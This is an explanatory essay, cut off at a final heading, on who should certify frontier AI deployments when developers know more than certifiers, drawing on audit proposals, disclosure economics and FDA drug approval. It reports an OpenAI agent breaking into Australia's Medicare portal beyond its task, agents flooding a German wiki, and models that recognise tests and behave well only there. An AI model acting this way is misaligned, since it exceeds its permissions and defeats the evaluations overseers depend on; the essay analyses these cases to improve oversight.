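# Who should certify frontier AI deployments when the developer knows more than the certifier

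## What is being certified, and what the developer knows that others do not

A frontier AI system is a general-purpose AI model, with the software around it, that performs at or near the best level anyone has reached. A handful of companies build such systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Before a company deploys a new one, somebody has to judge whether it is safe enough. That includes judging whether it would help someone break into a bank's computers or make a biological weapon, and whether it would do damage by itself while carrying out an ordinary task. Certification means making that judgement against a standard. The certifier can be a government agency, a private auditor, an insurer or the developer, which knows the system best and has the most to gain from approval.

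Deployment means releasing a model to customers or using it inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal by nearly fifty researchers for outside inspection of AI companies, counts both as deployment. A developer can keep its most dangerous model for its own staff, and a certifier who tests only the public product will miss it.

A certifier can approve an unsafe system, or refuse a safe one and so delay or prevent its benefits. Being stricter reduces false approvals but causes more false refusals. To reduce both, the certifier needs better evidence, and the developer holds most of the evidence about a frontier system.

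### Five jobs under one name

Certifying a model involves five jobs, each of which could fall to a different body. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), which compares auditing in nine high-risk industries, divides an audit into three of them: developing the method and rules, collecting evidence, and judging that evidence. It treats enforcement, the fourth job, separately. The fifth is deciding whether to certify the model.

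If the worry is that a model could help an amateur make a pathogen, someone has to set a standard for how much help is too much. That could be a legislature, an agency, a standards body, or the developer in its own safety policy. The developer's staff, a government institute, a hired firm, or a university laboratory could gather the evidence by running tests and collecting documents. The tester or a separate panel may then judge whether the results meet the standard. A regulator with licensing powers could decide whether to release the model; where there is none, the company's executives decide. Enforcement can mean a regulator's fine, a lawsuit, an insurer's refusal to pay, or an accreditation body withdrawing a careless auditor's accreditation.

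So "independently tested" may describe only one of the five jobs. SecureBio, a nonprofit that examines what AI models can do in biology, tested OpenAI's Astra model before its public release, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). SecureBio gathered evidence, but OpenAI made the decision to release the model.

### What the developer knows

Private information means facts about a system that the developer knows and the certifier does not. Much of it is mundane, such as what text and code went into training and which behaviour earned reward, the score a model is trained to increase. The developer can know, for example, whether the model was rewarded for finishing a task by any means. The developer also has earlier checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training), as well as research models and customer variants that no outsider has tried. Brundage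 and colleagues warn that an audit can mislead even when it correctly finds a flagship product well controlled, because a riskier system may be running elsewhere in the company.

The developer knows which tests it ran but left out of its report. It holds the incident logs and knows where its monitoring has gaps, including which records nobody reads. Its managers hear the doubts of staff, some of whom may be under pressure to sign off in time for a launch. It also knows the planned release date, the customers, and the filters and tools the finished product will have. A change to any filter or tool can make the product behave differently from the version the certifier tested.

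An incident in Australia in 2026 illustrates how long such a fact can stay inside a company. On 18 June an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out multi-step computer tasks with little supervision, was researching public spending on medicine. It opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline drawn from emails and texts tabled in parliament, puts the break-in at four or five in the morning of 19 June, Australian time. The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and it had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It found a way to make the Medicare portal's server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting interface, then read parts of program files and settings and wrote a small test file.

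OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

The dates matter more for certification than the damage does. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the access in August, during a review of training incidents that followed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a US technology company. Its security team had recorded the Medicare incident by 12 August. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff noticed the message the next afternoon. So the evidence was in OpenAI's records for almost two months before OpenAI recognised it, and OpenAI then knew about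 the access for at least four weeks before Australia did.

*OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why Australia's own systems had raised no alarm. Anyone judging OpenAI's control over its agents in late August would have lacked a directly relevant fact. The agent was being evaluated at the time and was neither on sale nor doing work for the company, so a certifier who began looking on release day would be too late.

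Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October and said the company had learned "that it is better to inform, even with partial information". That suggests, but does not prove, that OpenAI had waited for a fuller picture. OpenAI had kept at least one other episode to itself besides Medicare. In early September outside researchers reported roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German wiki for software developers, and the company then acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed them, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Misalignment is the industry's word for AI behaviour that nobody intended. OpenAI said the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment that appears in training, evaluation or deployment, in a statement quoted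 in Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. Without such a standard, the developer largely decides what outsiders are told.

### What neither side knows

The developer also does not know some of what a certifier wants to know. A typical evaluation gives a model a series of questions or staged tasks, and the results hold for those questions and tasks. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure such results are informative about other settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, thinks researchers do not yet know how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively. Each step from a single model to a full system to several agents working together adds new sources of variation.

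Models that recognise tests make the problem worse. Suppose a model misbehaves in one real task out of a hundred, but recognises nine tests in ten and behaves perfectly in those. A thousand test tasks will then reveal about one case of misbehaviour instead of ten, and the developer will see the same misleadingly low count as everyone else. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in an open statement that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in settings where they believe nobody is watching or controlling them. This is one insider's judgement, and NPR gives no figure for how often it happens.

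Other researchers find the tests more informative. Mallen thinks there is fairly strong evidence that when current models game a task, they do so without any long-term goal beyond it. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI research nonprofit, counts evaluation results among the best evidence the industry has. He and Selsam can both be right, because the best available evidence may still be too weak to justify approving a system that will work unsupervised for long stretches.

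This limits what more access can achieve, since access only gives the certifier facts the developer already has. If the developer cannot tell whether a model scored well because it behaves well or because it recognised the test, a certifier with full access to the company's files cannot tell either. An outsider with access to the model's internals might invent a better test, but the new knowledge would then come from the research, which the developer could also have done. The Medicare logs before August are an awkward intermediate case, because nobody knew what they showed but a patient inspector with access could have found out.

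### How far an outsider can see

Black-box access is the most limited form. The certifier sends prompts and reads the model's responses, which will reveal a dangerous skill if the certifier knows how to draw it out. A developer can also let the certifier switch off the safety filters or read the model's written reasoning. White-box access lets the certifier examine the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and the activity inside the model as it works. Gray-box access falls between black-box and white-box access.

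A certifier cannot learn from any of this that a safety team asked for a delay and was overruled. For that it needs company records (incident reports, risk assessments, meeting notes, accounts of how the company used its computing power) and interviews with staff, who can say where the company departs from its written policy. It also needs time. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with Astra, and SecureBio got four. According to a voluntary standard among evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty.

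Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold information. Trade secrets can leak, and a thief who takes a model's weights can run the model without any of its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to work under controls that other industries already use, such as the closed rooms where a prospective buyer's team reads a company's confidential files before a merger.

They also propose a scale, the AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4), for how much an audit can establish. At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust.

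| Level | Length and rough cost | What the auditor gets | What can still escape notice | Feasible (as estimated in January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Queries to several versions of one system, with filters on or off; some documents; talks with key staff | Skills that take sophisticated prompting to bring out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | Already |
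| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Gray-box access; samples of training logs; past incidents; interviews across departments | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; long-running concealment | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any process or decision; continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
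| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Hardware checks, short-notice inspections and several independent teams on top of full access | Evasion techniques that nobody has yet thought of | Possibly late 2027 |

The paper rates the best current practice at AAL-1. One example is a review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models commit sabotage, carried out by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. At the end of 2025, most evaluators were well below that level and had no more access than an ordinary customer. Even the best outside audits could catch a developer's carelessness but could not be expected to catch deliberate deception. An AAL-1 audit would probably have missed the Medicare incident too, since it covers one system and largely accepts the company's account. An AAL-2 auditor would have asked about past incidents, but OpenAI had no information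 to provide before August.

Brundage and colleagues say doubts would remain even at AAL-3, including about weaknesses in the best current alignment techniques that neither the developer nor the certifier knows of. The scale is a proposal, and they describe their cost estimates as having very high uncertainty. Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies and would gain from more demand for audits. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for every frontier system and AAL-2 soon for the leading companies. In September 2026 Anthropic announced employee-like access for evaluators from Accenture, a consulting firm, which goes somewhat beyond ordinary testing arrangements.

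### Who does the auditing in other high-risk industries

Governments have made different choices about who should hold this access in different industries. Stein and colleagues looked for a pattern in those choices across nine regimes. Eight are in the United States and cover civil aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, financial securities, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, government contractors and power grids. The ninth is the European Union's regime for large online platforms.

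For each, they scored seven conditions as low, medium or high, often using rough proxies. They used the length of the technical standards and the share still in draft to estimate uncertainty about the risk, salaries to estimate how rare the skills were, and Google News results to estimate public concern. They then compared the scores with how involved public bodies are in writing the rules, collecting evidence, judging it and checking the auditors.

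Public bodies do more of the auditing when outsiders could suffer serious harm, the risk is uncertain, checking a firm's claims is expensive, and the information is sensitive. The study calls these four conditions together criticality. Public bodies also do more in concentrated markets, where there are fewer firms to audit. Nuclear cybersecurity and aviation combine high criticality with a concentrated market. Radio devices, by contrast, are too numerous for an agency to examine each one and have less potential for harm, so private auditors collect and judge the evidence while the public body judges the auditors.

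From this the study derives a rule in three steps:

1. Ask how critical the audit is. A critical one calls for a public body or an auditor that a public body appoints. An auditor of the company's own choosing will do only where people understand the risk well and the tests are standardised.
2. Ask who has the staff, expertise and access, or could build them efficiently. A high volume of audits with little sensitive information favours private firms.
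3. Choose the type of auditor whose independence and resources fit those answers: a public body, a publicly appointed auditor, an auditor the company selects, or the company's own staff.

Stein and colleagues propose that public bodies be directly involved in gray-box and white-box tests of advanced AI for critical risks. Private auditors under public oversight could handle company governance, most security checks and standard black-box benchmarks.

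The study records who audits but does not measure whether the auditing works. It assumes that a regime does better when the auditor suits the conditions. Aviation is a reason for caution, since it ranks near the top for public involvement but still produced the Boeing 737 MAX, which Brundage and colleagues cite as a warning about self-certification. A harder problem is that AI's own score is uncertain. Averaged over all the conditions, on a scale from 1 to 3, company accounts score 1.43 and nuclear cybersecurity 2.66, while advanced AI could score anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86. The rule therefore cannot be used to settle who should audit AI without first deciding how dangerous AI is.

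The choice of certifier greatly affects how many people a government must employ. Stein and colleagues made what they call a first, simplistic estimate by scaling staffing in other industries to a US AI industry worth $25 billion in 2024. The government would need 600 to 900 employees if it followed the aviation pattern and 1,250 to 2,000 if it followed the nuclear cybersecurity pattern. If it only supervised private auditors, as it does for company accounts, it would need fewer than 30.

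## How hidden information changes an approval decision

A certifier has to decide whether to approve a model without being certain that it is safe. Suppose that releasing a safe model brings a benefit B, releasing an unsafe one does harm H, and refusing brings neither. If p is the probability that the model is safe, the expected value of releasing it is pB − (1 − p)H. This is positive when p exceeds H/(B + H), the approval threshold. The threshold is 50% if the harm equals the benefit, and 20/21, or about 95.2%, if the harm is twenty times the benefit.

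B is the gain from approving a deployment rather than refusing it, so if refusal would leave customers with a worse product, avoiding that loss counts as part of B. Two certifiers can agree about every test result and still disagree about release because they assign different values to H.

In a hypothetical case, 90% of the models that reach the certifier are safe, B is 1 and H is 20, so the threshold is 95.2%. Releasing every model would yield an average of 0.9 − 2 = −1.1 per model, so a certifier with no further evidence should refuse them all, including the 90% that are safe.

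A test that passes 95% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones would pass 855 safe models and 20 unsafe ones out of 1,000. A model that passes is 97.7% likely to be safe, which is above the threshold, while one that fails is only 36% likely to be. Approving only the models that pass yields 855 − 400 = 455 per 1,000 models tested, or an average of +0.455 per model. All of that value depends on the developer running the test once and reporting the actual result.

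### Failed tests that the certifier never sees

If the developer makes k independent attempts and shows the certifier only a pass, an unsafe model gets through with probability 1 − 0.8^k and a safe one with probability 1 − 0.05^k. The certificate doesn't show how many attempts the developer made.

| What the certifier approves | Safe models released | Unsafe models released | Chance that an approved model is safe | Value per model |
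|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 100% | 90% | −1.10 |
| A pass on one honest test | 95% | 20% | 97.7% | +0.455 |
| The better of two attempts | 99.8% | 36% | 96.1% | +0.18 |
| The best of three attempts | 99.99% | 48.8% | 94.9% | −0.08 |
| Passes on two tests, with both results shown | 90.3% | 4% | 99.5% | +0.73 |

With three hidden attempts, the probability that the model is safe falls below the threshold, so the certifier should no longer accept the certificate. Refusing everything yields zero, which is better than the −0.08 from accepting, but it keeps 900 safe models in every thousand off the market, and honest developers are refused because of what others might have hidden.

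The harm comes from hiding failures, not from repeated testing itself. A second test raises the value from 0.455 to 0.73 if the developer shows both results and the certifier requires two passes, but lowers it to 0.18 if the developer hides failures.

A developer can make an extra attempt in many ways, such as testing another checkpoint, rewording the prompts or changing how it grades the answers. Rerunning the same questions on the same model will mostly repeat the same mistakes, so the example, which assumes independent attempts, overstates what simple repetition can do. Attempts with fresh questions are closer to independent.

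The same arithmetic applies to auditor shopping. If the developer hires three auditors who each run the test once, and forwards only a favourable report, the certifier's figure is again 94.9%, even though every auditor was honest. This works best when the auditors make different mistakes. If all three used the same questions, the second and third would rarely contradict the first. Varied methods therefore help a certifier who sees every report, but they also help a developer who hides some. Drug companies have similarly published their favourable trials and left others unpublished.

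### When silence gives the developer away

The certifier could treat a missing result as a bad one. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), explained why this should work. Suppose four developers have models that are 99%, 96%, 80% and 40% likely to be safe, and each has documents that prove it. If they all stay silent, the certifier can only assume the average, about 79%. The developer at 99% therefore gains by showing its documents. That lowers the average among the silent developers to 72%, so the developer at 96% shows its documents too. The average then drops to 60%, the developer at 80% does the same, and the certifier can infer from the last developer's silence how unsafe its model is.

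This happens only if the certifier knows that every developer has the documents. The documents must also cost little to show and be impossible to forge, and each developer must want the certifier's estimate to be as high as possible. The argument allows developers to stay silent but not to lie.

Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) dropped the assumption that outsiders know the company has something to disclose. Suppose that half the developers in the worked example have run the test once, half have not, and the certifier cannot tell which have. Developers whose models passed disclose the result. The rest stay silent, and 84% of their models, which either failed or were never tested, are safe. The certifier cannot tell a failed model, which is only 36% likely to be safe, from an untested one.

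This does no harm in the example, because 84% is still below the 95.2% threshold, so the certifier refuses anyone who shows nothing. But if H were 4 instead of 20, the threshold would be 80%, and the certifier would release the whole silent group, including the failures. Dye's problem therefore matters most where developers can release by default without a certificate, because there a developer gains by saying nothing.

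Developers also sometimes fail to report a problem because they don't know about it. OpenAI could not have reported the Medicare break-in before noticing it in its own records. A rule that punishes companies for bad results they know about, without requiring them to look for such results, gives them a reason to look less. Looking less is a hidden action, meaning conduct the certifier cannot observe, and it is harder to police than a hidden document.

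The number of attempts is easier to deal with. Henry and Ottaviani (2019) note in *Research and the Approval Process* that private test results need not change the outcome if the applicant can prove what it found and the evaluator can see how long the research lasted. In the worked example, a certifier who knows the developer ran three tests but receives only one pass can infer that the other two failed, and would put the chance of safety at 14%. A log that records each test before it begins would therefore achieve much of what full disclosure would, provided the developer cannot run unlogged tests.

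### Who pays for the evidence

Henry and Ottaviani mainly study evidence that costs money. In their model, an applicant pays for research a little at a time, and both sides watch the results and revise their estimate of p. The applicant earns the same from approval whether the product is good or bad. The evaluator gains from a good product and loses from a bad one, so its break-even point has the same form as H/(B + H).

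Suppose first that the applicant can apply only once and the certifier must decide immediately. The applicant tests until p reaches the threshold, then stops and applies. If testing were free and instant, the certifier in the worked example would approve all 900 safe models and 45 of the 100 unsafe ones. The safe models would bring a benefit of 900, and the unsafe ones would cause harm of 45 × 20, also 900. The certifier would approve 94.5% of the models and be no better off than if it had refused them all, because the applicant stops testing as soon as it has just enough evidence for approval.

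An evaluator who can keep requesting evidence will ask for more, because the applicant pays for it. Approval then takes longer and costs more, so the applicant gives up sooner when early results are disappointing, and some good products are never approved. The evaluator does better by announcing a standard in advance and keeping to it. The best standard is stricter than the minimum that would justify approval but more lenient than what the evaluator would demand if it could keep asking. Henry and Ottaviani show that both sides prefer this standard to open-ended requests.

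They also compare the arrangements by their effect on everyone's combined welfare. If research is free and delay costs nothing, an announced standard produces no mistakes. But when research is expensive enough or delay is costly enough, they find that society does better if the applicant chooses when to apply and the evaluator must answer at once, because an evaluator with more power ignores the applicant's costs and profits. This is a real argument against a demanding certifier, but it is hard to apply to frontier AI because it counts a dollar of the developer's profit as equal to a dollar of harm to the public and assumes that both sides can see the test results.

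The burden of proof falls on whoever must produce evidence to change the certifier's default decision. If 90% of models are safe and approval requires a 95.2% probability of safety, the certifier refuses until the developer pays for a convincing test. If approval requires only an 80% probability, the certifier approves by default, and an outsider would have to pay to show that a particular model is dangerous.

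### The test also changes who applies

So far we have assumed that 90% of the models submitted for approval are safe. In practice, developers choose whether to apply, and an easy test attracts a larger share of unsafe models. If only 80% of submitted models were safe, a model that passed the same honest test would have a 95% chance of being safe, just under the threshold.

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the effect with a drug trial that costs the company $10 million and leads to approval of 5% of useless drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is useless has an expected revenue of $5 million, less than the cost of the trial, so it doesn't apply. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same trial brings an expected $50 million, so the company applies. If companies then submitted twenty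 useless drugs for every effective one, 56% of the approved drugs would be useless. Cutting the false approval rate to 0.5% would make it unprofitable again to submit a useless drug.

A bad applicant stays out when its chance of passing, multiplied by the profit from approval, is no more than the cost of applying. Bates and colleagues call an arrangement that meets this condition incentive-aligned. They prove that a regulator who doesn't know how many bad applicants exist, and who wants to do as well as possible in the worst case, should choose only an incentive-aligned arrangement. Otherwise, bad products are profitable to submit, and if there are enough of them, they overwhelm the good ones.

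The reward can also vary with the strength of the evidence. Before the trial, the applicant chooses a schedule that sets how much profit each possible result would allow. The schedule is acceptable if a useless product would, on average, earn back no more than the cost of the trial. Multiplying that cost by any e-value, a statistical score that averages at most 1 when the product is useless, gives an acceptable schedule. The regulator can therefore check a proposal without knowing anything about the product.

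For frontier AI, the condition is hard to meet with test fees alone. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs at most about $600,000. If approval were worth a hypothetical $1 billion to the developer, applying with an unsafe model would be unprofitable only if the audit passed fewer than 0.06% of such models. The illustrative test passes 20%. A certifier would need a much larger fee, a penalty for unsafe releases, or some other way of making failure expensive.

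Later papers relax these assumptions. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) give the company private beliefs about its product and let the regulator balance false approvals against false refusals. They find a critical test threshold, with the regulator's errors changing in a predictable direction on either side of it, and check the model against public data on drug approvals. In *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025), neither side knows the truth, and the regulator offers several tests at different prices so that the applicant's choice reveals how confident it is. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) extends the approach to experiments that change as results come in. Uncertainty on the applicant's side matters for AI because a developer may sincerely believe that an unsafe model is safe, and will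 then apply even under a rule that would deter anyone who knew the truth.

### Which rules a regulator can enforce from outputs alone

Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to AI in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* and examine which rules it could enforce. In their model, a provider pays a fee C to enter the market and picks a licence from a menu. The regulator samples the service's outputs, and the licence specifies how the results determine a cap on the provider's earnings, up to a maximum R. Singh and colleagues define a perfect market outcome as one in which providers that break the rule choose to stay out, because they expect to earn no more than the fee from any licence, while those that meet the rule can expect to profit from at least one.

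The paper describes each provider by its evidence distribution, the probabilities of the results that the regulator might see when it samples the service. Its main theorem is that a menu with a perfect market outcome exists if and only if the set of rule-breaking distributions is closed and convex, known as a credal set. The set is convex if any random mixture of rule-breaking distributions also breaks the rule, and closed if it contains its boundary.

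To prove one half of the result, suppose a provider has two rule-breaking models, each of which would earn at most C on every licence if used alone. If the provider flips a coin for each user to decide which model answers, its expected earnings are the average of the two, which is also at most C. A menu that keeps out both models therefore keeps out the mixture too, which is a mistake if the rule treats the mixture as compliant. Adding a licence that pays the mixture more than C does not help, because that licence would also pay at least one of the two models more than C. The other half follows from a standard theorem in geometry, which implies that when the set of rule-breakers is closed and convex, each compliant provider has a licence that separates it from all the rule-breakers.

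Suppose a speech recogniser must be right more than 65% of the time for each of two accents. One model scores 90% and 50%, another scores 50% and 90%, and both fail. Choosing between them by coin flip gives an average of 70% for each accent, which passes. Singh and colleagues regard this kind of mixing as evasion because neither model has improved. One could also argue that speakers of both accents now get a service that meets the standard as written, so the fault lies with the standard.

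The theorem creates a problem for checklists. A provider that fails any item on a checklist fails overall, so the full set of failures is the union of the sets for each item, and a union of convex sets is usually not convex. A regulator could therefore have ten rules that are each enforceable and be unable to enforce them together by this method. Singh and colleagues suggest two solutions. The regulator can treat every mixture of rule-breaking distributions as a violation, which excludes the cheats but also excludes some compliant providers. Or it can replace the separate minimums with a weighted average, which is enforceable but lets a good score on one item make up for a bad score on another. Few people would accept that in a standard that covers both cyberattacks and biological weapons.

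The two experiments are small, and neither involved a frontier model. In the first, a simulation, a provider mixed three forbidden distributions in equal parts and got a licence from a regulator that tested against each of the three separately, but not from one that tested against all their mixtures. In the second, the regulator wanted to exclude image classifiers that identified birds by the background instead of the bird. The licence of a model trained to avoid this grew to the cap of 250, while the model that relied on backgrounds did not earn back its fee of 15.

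The assumption about access is strong. The regulator has only black-box access, and Singh and colleagues treat rules about a model's internal properties as unenforceable because outsiders cannot observe them. The regulator therefore cannot see most of the evidence an AAL-2 or AAL-3 auditor would want, including incident records and training logs. The regulator's sample must also resemble what users get. If a model recognises tests and behaves well in them, the theorem applies to the distribution the regulator sampled, which differs from the one users get.

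Singh and colleagues concede that real providers may be averse to risk, not fully rational, or able to coordinate with one another. They also warn that a badly chosen definition of rule-breaking could make weak standards look legitimate. The scheme works by making violations unprofitable, so a developer that misjudges its own model, or does not care about the money, can still enter.

### Auditors and the people who pay them

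A certifier that cannot test a model itself will rely on an auditor, which may have its own interests. Suppose the auditor reports a failed test as a pass with probability q. In the worked example, the value of approving every model reported as passing becomes 0.455 − 1.555q, which is negative once q exceeds about 29%. An auditor that honestly reports seven in ten failures (q = 30%) is therefore slightly worse than no auditor.

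q can rise without a bribe. An auditor who hopes to be hired again can read a borderline result generously or accept a doubtful explanation, and field studies of pollution auditors have found that those paid by the firms they inspect skew their reports in the firms' favor. If an auditor expects $2 million of future work from a client and sees a 5% chance of losing $20 million because a false report is exposed, the expected loss is $1 million, half the value of the future work.

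Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) models an owner, a worker, and a supervisor who sometimes obtains proof of something the worker would rather hide. The supervisor can suppress the proof but cannot forge it. The worker will pay the supervisor up to what silence is worth to the worker. To prevent this, the owner must either reward the supervisor at least that much for reporting or reduce what the worker gains from silence. A frontier AI developer can gain billions of dollars from passing an audit, which is too much for auditors' fees to match. The remaining options are penalties, a greater chance of detection, and rules that stop the developer from rewarding the auditor later.

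Even an honest certifier may tell the public little. In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999), Alessandro Lizzeri considered a monopoly certifier that can find out a product's quality and decide in advance how much of it to reveal. Suppose the value of products to buyers is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and only the sellers know each product's value. The certifier can charge 50 and certify everyone who pays, without grades. Buyers assume that an uncertified product is worthless, and they pay 50, the average value, for a certified one. Every seller therefore buys the certificate, the certifier keeps all the money, and buyers learn nothing. If some products have negative value to buyers, the certifier screens those out and reveals only that the rest meet a minimum standard.

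Lizzeri also finds that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. But competition also makes auditor shopping possible. A government that licenses several AI auditors would therefore need to require them to disclose every engagement, including any that ended without a certificate.

In *Certification and Market Transparency* (2017), Konrad Stahl and Roland Strausz examine whether the buyer or the seller should pay for certification. A seller buys a certificate to prove that its product is good, so buyers can draw conclusions when a seller doesn't buy one. A buyer pays to check a suspicion, which is only sometimes worth the cost. Stahl and Strausz conclude that the market is more transparent, and society better off, when the seller pays.

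This seems to contradict the worry about auditors who depend on their clients because Stahl and Strausz assume that the certifier reports honestly whoever pays, while Tirole's supervisor does not. The two results are compatible if the developer pays but someone else chooses the auditor, sets the fee and awards the next contract. Charging customers instead would have another weakness for frontier AI, because the victims of a cyberattack or an engineered pathogen may never have bought the product.

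### Leaving the decision to the developer

A certifier could let the developer decide, since the developer knows more. Suppose the developer in the worked example knows for certain whether its model is safe. If an unsafe release would cost it more than it earns, through lawsuits, fines or lost customers, it releases the model only in the 90% of cases where the model is safe. The value is then +0.9, about twice that of one honest test. If an unsafe release would cost it less than it earns, it always releases, and the value is −1.1. A certifier who assigns probability d to an unsafe release costing the developer more than it earns expects 2d − 1.1 from letting the developer decide. That beats the honest test only when d is above roughly 78%.

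A developer that knows its model is unsafe will hold it back even if it would lose only slightly more than it earns from release. But an unsure developer that gains 1 from a safe release and has a net loss of 5 from an unsafe one will release any model that is more than 83% likely to be safe, while society's threshold is 95.2%. It would therefore release every untested model in the example. Since developers are often unsure, their losses from an unsafe release need to come close to the full harm, H.

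Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, studied the same tradeoff between information and bias inside firms. A boss can ask a better-informed subordinate for a report and then decide, or let the subordinate decide. The subordinate has a reason to slant the report, so the boss discounts it, and information is lost. Delegation uses all the subordinate's knowledge but lets the subordinate's bias affect the decision. Dessein shows that the boss should delegate as long as the conflict of interest is not too large compared with the boss's own uncertainty. Keeping a veto usually makes the boss worse off, unless the conflict is extreme.

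That result applies better to choosing an amount than to deciding yes or no. For yes-or-no decisions, *Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Norman Sørensen, 2014) finds that advice and delegation lead to the same outcome when the boss has no information of its own and the adviser's bias is small enough for the boss to follow the advice. Within that range, more bias leads to more bad approvals. In the worked example, the right to refuse is valuable when the bias is large. A developer that would release every model will also describe every model as safe. A certifier who recognises this can ignore the claim and refuse, which yields 0 instead of −1.1.

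A certifier can have the right to refuse a deployment without controlling the decision. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its model, a boss and a subordinate each put effort into finding out which projects are good. If the boss finds out, she picks the project she prefers. Otherwise she approves whatever the subordinate proposes, because overruling him blindly would probably be worse. The subordinate then has real authority, even though the boss still has formal authority. This happens more often when the boss is overloaded. A government agency that could veto deployments but had only a handful of qualified staff would be in much the same position.

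In Aghion and Tirole's model, an uninformed boss rubber-stamps the subordinate's favourite project because she gains something from it even when it is not her own favourite. That assumption can fail when the product is dangerous. In the worked example, an uninformed certifier expects to lose 1.1 from each approval, so it should refuse. It will approve only if it believes the developer is careful, or if political pressure means that refusing would harm the certifier itself.

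Closer supervision also has a drawback in Aghion and Tirole's model, because a subordinate who expects the boss to overrule him puts less effort into finding good projects. They contrast this with cases where everyone knows in advance what counts as misconduct, such as embezzlement, and more monitoring produces better behaviour. AI certification involves both situations. Checking whether a developer hid a failed test is ordinary monitoring, but inventing a better test for a risk that nobody yet understands takes initiative, and much of the expertise for it is inside the companies.

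They also find that a subordinate whose interests differ sharply from the boss's will share less of what he knows if she can overrule him, because a better-informed boss is more likely to do so. A certifier that can block a release should therefore expect developers to volunteer less information than they would to an adviser without that power. It will need both a legal right to see the developers' records and staff of its own who can understand them.

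## Drug approval: a government agency that judges the applicant's own trials

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a company may sell a new medicine, has a legal right to the applicant's records and a large staff who can read them. Congress gave it these powers after two disasters. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill company sold a liquid form of a common strep-throat drug after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, which is used in antifreeze, and killed more than 100 people. Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes regulating AI in a similar way, opens with this case.

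In 1938 Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. But if the FDA did not object within 60 days, the drug could go on sale. In the early 1960s doctors found that thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects. Most of the victims lived outside the United States, because Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had refused to clear the drug. In 1962 Congress put the burden of proof on the company by requiring it to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and by no longer letting a drug go on sale just because the FDA had not objected.

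### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

A company first studies a new compound in cells and animals. Before testing it in people, the company must send the FDA the results, the manufacturing method and a plan for the first human trial. The agency has 30 days to block the trial. If it doesn't, and an ethics board approves the trial, the company can begin.

Human trials normally have three phases. The first tests for safe doses in a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers. The second gives the drug to up to several hundred patients, and the third to several hundred or several thousand. In the largest trials, researchers usually assign patients at random to receive either the drug or a placebo or existing treatment. Each later phase begins only if the earlier results justify exposing more people.

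Before the third phase, the company and the agency usually discuss the endpoint, the outcome that will count as success. For an antidepressant this might be the change in a patient's score on a depression scale after eight weeks. The company commits to the endpoint and the statistical method in advance, so it can't measure twenty outcomes and report the best one.

The company designs, pays for and runs the trials, often through contractors. It then sends the FDA the results and data on individual patients. FDA inspectors can visit the hospitals and compare patients' records with what the company submitted. The agency's statisticians redo the main calculations and try other assumptions, such as counting everyone who dropped out as a failure. Physicians and pharmacologists review the side effects. Salvador puts the review at 6 to 10 months. In difficult cases the agency also asks a panel of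 outside experts to discuss the evidence and vote, usually in public, but it can overrule them.

Approval covers one product for a particular use and doses. Afterwards the company must pass on reports of side effects, and the FDA can require further studies, change the warnings or withdraw approval. So the company does only one of the five jobs in certification, which is to gather the evidence under rules somebody else wrote.

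### What the agency sees that doctors don't

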